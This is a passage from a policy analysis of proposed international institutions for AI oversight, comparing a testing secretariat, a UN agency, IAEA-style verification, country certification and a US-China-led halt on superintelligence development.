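A secretariat might also make it easier to share sensitive material. The ten members would need 45 confidentiality agreements if every pair signed one, and only ten if each member signed with the secretariat instead. The secretariat could hold unpublished test questions and release them only when an exercise began. But one leak would then expose every member's questions, and governments would probably still not share their most sensitive findings.

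A secretariat would also be a real agent, with new opportunities for slack. Its staff might prefer exercises that are easy to finish and publish, such as another comparison of benchmarks, to difficult work on dangerous capabilities. They might look for new tasks to justify their posts. If they could recommend private evaluators, they could promote their own view of AI risk through groups that no member state controls. Abbott and colleagues' 2015 book suggests that international bodies orchestrate more when their member states disagree and supervise them loosely. Ten governments with different views on AI might well meet both conditions.

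Unusually for principals, the members already employ people who test AI models, so they could check much of what a secretariat did. Institutes that run models would find this much easier than those that don't, and the secretariat might come to serve the stronger institutes best.

A small secretariat seems worth trying if it only organises tests, pays for repeats and keeps records. The members could fund it for three years at a time and require it to publish how it chose each exercise. They could also give institutes that have never led an exercise first choice of languages and tasks.

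## A proposed AI agency: delegating standards and verification

A secretariat for the evaluation network would work for ten governments that already test AI models themselves. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wanted a more powerful institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The proposal is cautiously worded. It calls on UN member states to "explore" creating the institution and to build on existing mechanisms, so giving an existing agency a new task might be enough.

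Press reports differ on how many countries signed the statement. The list that Finland's president published on 21 September has 22 names. These represent 20 countries, because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) also gives 20. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21. Another country may have joined overnight, since the statement remains open to other leaders, or the higher count may include Finland twice.

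### How other governments responded

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point, according to Stanciuc. The American government rejects the whole idea. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told governments in June 2026 to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

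The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). He also saw no grounds for new global structures to restrict the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

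China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate standards and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, so it would not carry out inspections. China can easily support UN oversight in general terms while nobody is proposing to inspect its data centres.

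The Security Council can't create the agency if the United States uses its veto. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which is why the Assembly was able to set up the UN AI Panel, but it can't oblige a country to admit inspectors. Inspections would require a treaty or the consent of each country concerned.

Governments have meanwhile signed several smaller agreements.

| Agreement (2026) | Who signed | What they agreed |
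|---|---|---|
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | To ask UN members to explore an institution |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | 9 governments and 9 companies | To build a common evaluation framework and a shared repository of findings |
| UK–Norway statement, 12 November | 2 governments | To explore closer work between their national AI bodies |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | The United States and 9 partners | To protect sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse |

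The September call, the Paris declaration and the UK–Norway statement create no new body. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) comes closest, because its signatories promise to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help them share information about incidents. They leave safety standards to national authorities. France, Japan and the UK signed in Paris but were not on the September list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google did not, nor did any Chinese developer. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

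Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call, yet the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly creates no legal obligations. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the ten signatories to the American-led declaration. Three of them, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also signed the September call, and evidently see no need to choose between a UN institution and a small group led by the United States.

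In Barbados, Guterres repeated the request he had made to the General Assembly in September for a risk framework with independent oversight. States could adopt a framework without an agency, but someone independent would still have to provide the oversight.

### Setting standards

After a few years of seeing test methods and results from many countries, an agency's staff would know better than any one government which tests predict real trouble and which ones a careful developer can pass by preparing for them. Like the staff of a network secretariat, they might also drift toward tests that are easy to score, because numerical scores are easier to defend than judgements.

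Companies might influence the standards even more than the staff do. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for frontier AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hallas notes that the September call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body. This doesn't show capture, since a company can sincerely want rules that also protect the public. But a standard based on what the largest developers already do would cost them little and might be expensive for a smaller rival.

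The most likely form of mission creep is that the agency moves from writing tests to running them, and then to certifying models. Each step would look like support for the previous one. States could guard against this by requiring a separate vote before the agency offers any testing service.

The agency also needs a way to update standards quickly. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless one-third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets together make up half the world's merchant tonnage do. This rule favours action over delay but still gives some protection to the states with the most at stake.

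Copying the rule for AI, with computing power in place of tonnage, would let the United States, but not China, block any standard alone. According to the UN AI Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Requiring objections from several states that together hold half the computing power would remove the American veto, but also one of the few reasons for the United States to join. A milder option is to let states opt out of a standard if they publish the difference, as members of the International Civil Aviation Organization must when their aviation rules depart from its standards.

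### Calling states together

A capability threshold is a line such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help". The power to convene a meeting when a model crosses one seems the most modest of the three powers, because a meeting doesn't bind anyone. But the agency would know whether a model had crossed a threshold and most governments would not, so this power still gives it a good deal of influence over what governments worry about and when.

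False alarms would be a problem even with good tests. Suppose four in every 100 new models cross the threshold, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For every 100 models, the agency would call 3.6 justified meetings and 4.8 unjustified ones. With more than half the meetings unjustified, ministers would soon send junior staff. If a second laboratory had to confirm each positive result with an equally good test, and the two laboratories' errors were unrelated, the agency would call about 3.2 justified meetings and 0.2 unjustified ones, but it would miss about 0.8 dangerous models instead of 0.4.

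A director-general who can decide alone whether to call a meeting will come under pressure from the country where the developer is based. That country's government might try to have the director-general dismissed, as José Bustani was from the chemical weapons organisation. The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council, but Secretaries-General have rarely used this power.

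It would be safer to require the agency to call a meeting whenever two laboratories agree that a model has crossed a threshold, so that nobody could blame the director-general for following the rule. A group of, say, five member states should also be able to demand a meeting, in case the agency has missed something or is keeping quiet. States would still have to revise the thresholds often, and whoever drafts the revisions could make meetings more or less likely.

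### What the nuclear inspectorate shows about verification

"Enable verification" might mean only lending governments equipment. If it means inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the natural comparison.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's members meet once a year, but a board of 35 states has most of the control. The outgoing board chooses 13 members of the next board, including the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The board appoints the director general for four years, subject to the members' approval. Inspectors have something close to a trustee's independence in reporting what they find, but the states on the board vote on whether a state has broken its obligations.

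The state under inspection also has some control, because it can refuse particular inspectors. This helps keep out spies, but it also lets a government remove the people who know its programme best. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core team the IAEA had assigned to the country.

The IAEA's worst failure happened while its inspectors were doing what their mandate required, so it was not a case of slack. Their task was to confirm Iraq's declarations, and during the 1980s they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. Iraq was also running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were visiting. The world learned how much they had missed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

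States responded by giving the IAEA wider powers. Its board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites, and in 1997 approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples over wide areas. The members chose this expansion themselves, so it was not mission creep. But the process took six years, which would be far too slow for AI, and each country could choose whether to sign.

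The IAEA has no intelligence service, so it relies partly on intelligence from governments to know where to look. In 1993 the United States showed the board satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. The director general asked to inspect them, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The intelligence was useful, but few countries can supply any, and those that can will mostly report on their rivals. An agency might therefore treat countries unfairly even if all its accusations were correct, because nobody had sent it evidence about the countries it didn't accuse.

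An agency can at least check the information it receives from states. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had supplied the documents and was about to invade Iraq, partly because of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes.

Iran's 2025 complaint is harder to judge. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, after a critical report from the director general, Rafael Grossi. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of bias and said his report had given Israel a pretext. Grossi replied that nobody could really believe a report had caused the war, and that his report contained nothing new. Iran suspended cooperation in July, and the inspectors left.

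Some of the allegations the IAEA pursued started with Israeli intelligence. But its own samples from places Iran hadn't declared contained uranium particles, and it was the board, made up of states, that voted on the breach. Days after the bombing began, Grossi said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, something a captured director general would probably not have said. It is harder to tell whether Western pressure influenced the report's timing or tone.

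Iran's reaction points to a danger that exists even when inspectors are impartial. They collect detailed information about a country's most sensitive sites, so a country that expects an attack has a reason to stop cooperating.

### Where AI differs from uranium

Governments own or tightly control most nuclear facilities, whereas private companies train nearly all frontier models. An agency could enter a company's offices only if the home government had agreed and passed a law requiring the company to comply. This adds a step to the chain of delegation, and a government could sign the treaty and pass the law but enforce it weakly. However, a company's employees can leave and disclose what they know, so the confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris would help an inspectorate more in AI than in a state weapons programme.

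A more basic difference is that AI models can be copied. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and compare the result with the records. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so an unexplained gap of that size matters. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would find nothing missing.

For this reason, most verification proposals concentrate on chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Inspectors can count them and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. Chip counts are good evidence of whether a country could train a large new model, but poor evidence of what people do with an existing one, particularly after its developer has published it for download.

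Inspection could also expose secrets. A visitor to an enrichment plant might learn something about centrifuge design, and inspectors there already work under special limits. In AI, a valuable training method may fit on one page. Governments could reduce the risk with a technique that lets inspectors check a training run without taking away any secrets. The developer stores regular snapshots of the model during training and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. The inspectors then rerun random stretches of training on a sealed computer at the company's site, where they can see only whether the result matches the next fingerprint.

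If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But small differences between chips can stop two correct runs from matching exactly, so inspectors would have to allow some tolerance, and a developer might hide falsified work within it.

The method checks only the training that a developer has declared, which is the same weakness that nuclear inspections had before 1991. A secret data centre would produce no fingerprints, so an AI inspectorate would depend on chip sales records, satellite pictures and national intelligence, which is biased when states share it selectively.

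### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would set standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose national regulators enforced them. It would avoid most contact with companies. They modelled it on the civil aviation and shipping organisations and on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

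National regulators would license and inspect developers, so the international agency would see few company secrets. It would audit the regulators, perhaps by requesting the files on a random sample of their decisions. The main hidden action is lax domestic enforcement, since a regulator may have excellent rules but never refuse a licence.

Other countries would enforce the agency's verdict through trade. They would refuse imports of products that used AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country inputs such as advanced chips. The agency couldn't penalise anyone. Governments would keep strong control, because each would decide whether to close its market. A country could leave at any time, but it would lose trade for as long as the others kept to the agreement.

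Trade penalties work best against countries whose AI the other members can do without. Customers of a small supplier could switch if the agency refused to certify it, but refusing to certify the United States would force the other members to give up many of the best models or admit that the certificate meant little. Staff would foresee this and be tempted to judge large countries leniently, much as the International Monetary Fund makes exceptions for countries important to the United States.

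The proposal also leaves out military AI, and rivals might not be satisfied with a certificate based mostly on a government's supervision of its own companies. Trager and several colleagues have since studied how outsiders could check the use of computing power more directly. The 2023 design still looks workable for ordinary commercial risks, where governments mainly want to know that a trading partner has a competent regulator.

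### A halt led by the United States and China

A more drastic design is a draft treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until it can be developed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the evaluation network used in its first joint test in 2024, took about 38 times as many calculations as the treaty would allow.

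The draft would also require owners of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The arithmetic supports such a small number. At a typical 40% of its rated speed, one H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a hidden cluster of that size poses little threat. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would need 18 days. Inspectors who visited every few months could miss a complete illegal run, so they would have to find such a cluster before it started work.

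Limits on computing power stop working if researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it, so the treaty would also ban some research. This ban would give the agent much more discretion than the chip rules, because inspectors can count chips but someone has to judge whether a paper on training methods is dangerous. Specialists worried about superintelligence might interpret the ban very broadly, and governments could use it to silence inconvenient scientists. If states adopted such a ban, they would be wise to have a separate panel review the agent's decisions and to publish the reasons for them.

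The proposal acknowledges several of its drawbacks: the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It defends these sacrifices on the grounds that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Anyone who considers that danger much smaller will find them absurdly large.

| | IAEA | Certification of countries | Halt led by the United States and China |
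|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leadership | The board, with the members' approval | Member governments | In practice, the United States and China would both have to agree |
| Who can overrule it | Nobody rewrites the inspectors' findings, but the board decides whether there was a breach | Each importing country, by keeping its market open | In practice, either leading country, by refusing to act |
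| Who can leave | Any state, on three months' notice from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any state, at the cost of trade | Any state, on a year's notice |

The draft's exit clause is unusually strict. A departing state would have to spend its year of notice showing that it could no longer build the forbidden systems, mainly by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. Otherwise the remaining members could still act against it. This deals with the North Korean problem, where a state leaves a treaty once it has what it needs. But a great power is very unlikely to give up its clusters, and the coalition would have to choose between doing nothing and confronting it. The agreement would probably not survive the departure of the United States or China.

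### Would the United States and China delegate verification?

The two governments may prefer to check each other. Together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem. Each has an intelligence service that knows more about the other than a new agency would know for years. They would also avoid showing their secrets to inspectors from dozens of countries, and neither could be outvoted by states with no frontier companies.

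There are precedents for bilateral arrangements. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia each inspected the other's forces up to 18 times a year without an international inspectorate. In September 2026, the United States rejected global governance at the UN but also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. American officials seem to object much more to sharing authority with a large group than to talking to China.

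New START also shows how fragile a bilateral arrangement can be. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 as relations collapsed over Ukraine. The treaty had no third-party agency, so each side could take its complaints only to the other.

An international body could help with problems that the United States and China can't solve by inspecting each other. If American inspectors accused China of cheating, or Chinese inspectors accused the United States, many governments would suspect a political motive. A finding from Brazilian or Swiss inspectors would be more likely to persuade the countries whose sanctions or chip exports mattered. Neutral inspectors would also have less use for the commercial secrets they saw, although either government might try to recruit them. Companies can also rent computing power in other countries,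 whose governments have little reason to admit American and Chinese inspectors under an agreement they had no part in.

Delegation also requires the two governments to give up control even when a finding could oblige one of them to stop a programme it considers vital. If the inspectorate performed badly, the high voting thresholds that protected it would also make it hard to remove. Each government might reasonably prefer a weaker check that it controls.

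After years of suspicion about each other's nuclear plans, Argentina and Brazil compromised in 1991 by creating a joint agency in which Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. Each country therefore has inspectors it trusts to be suspicious of the other. The IAEA also verifies both countries, so the rest of the world has a check that doesn't depend on the two of them staying honest.

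The United States and China are much more powerful and much further apart than Argentina and Brazil were, and neither has proposed a joint inspectorate for AI. Still, one could start with a narrow task, such as confirming the number of chips in declared data centres, and an international agency could later repeat a sample of its checks. For now, the American position rules out the international checks. A bilateral inspectorate is also unlikely soon, but it would require less of Washington, and the two governments could build on the incident deal.
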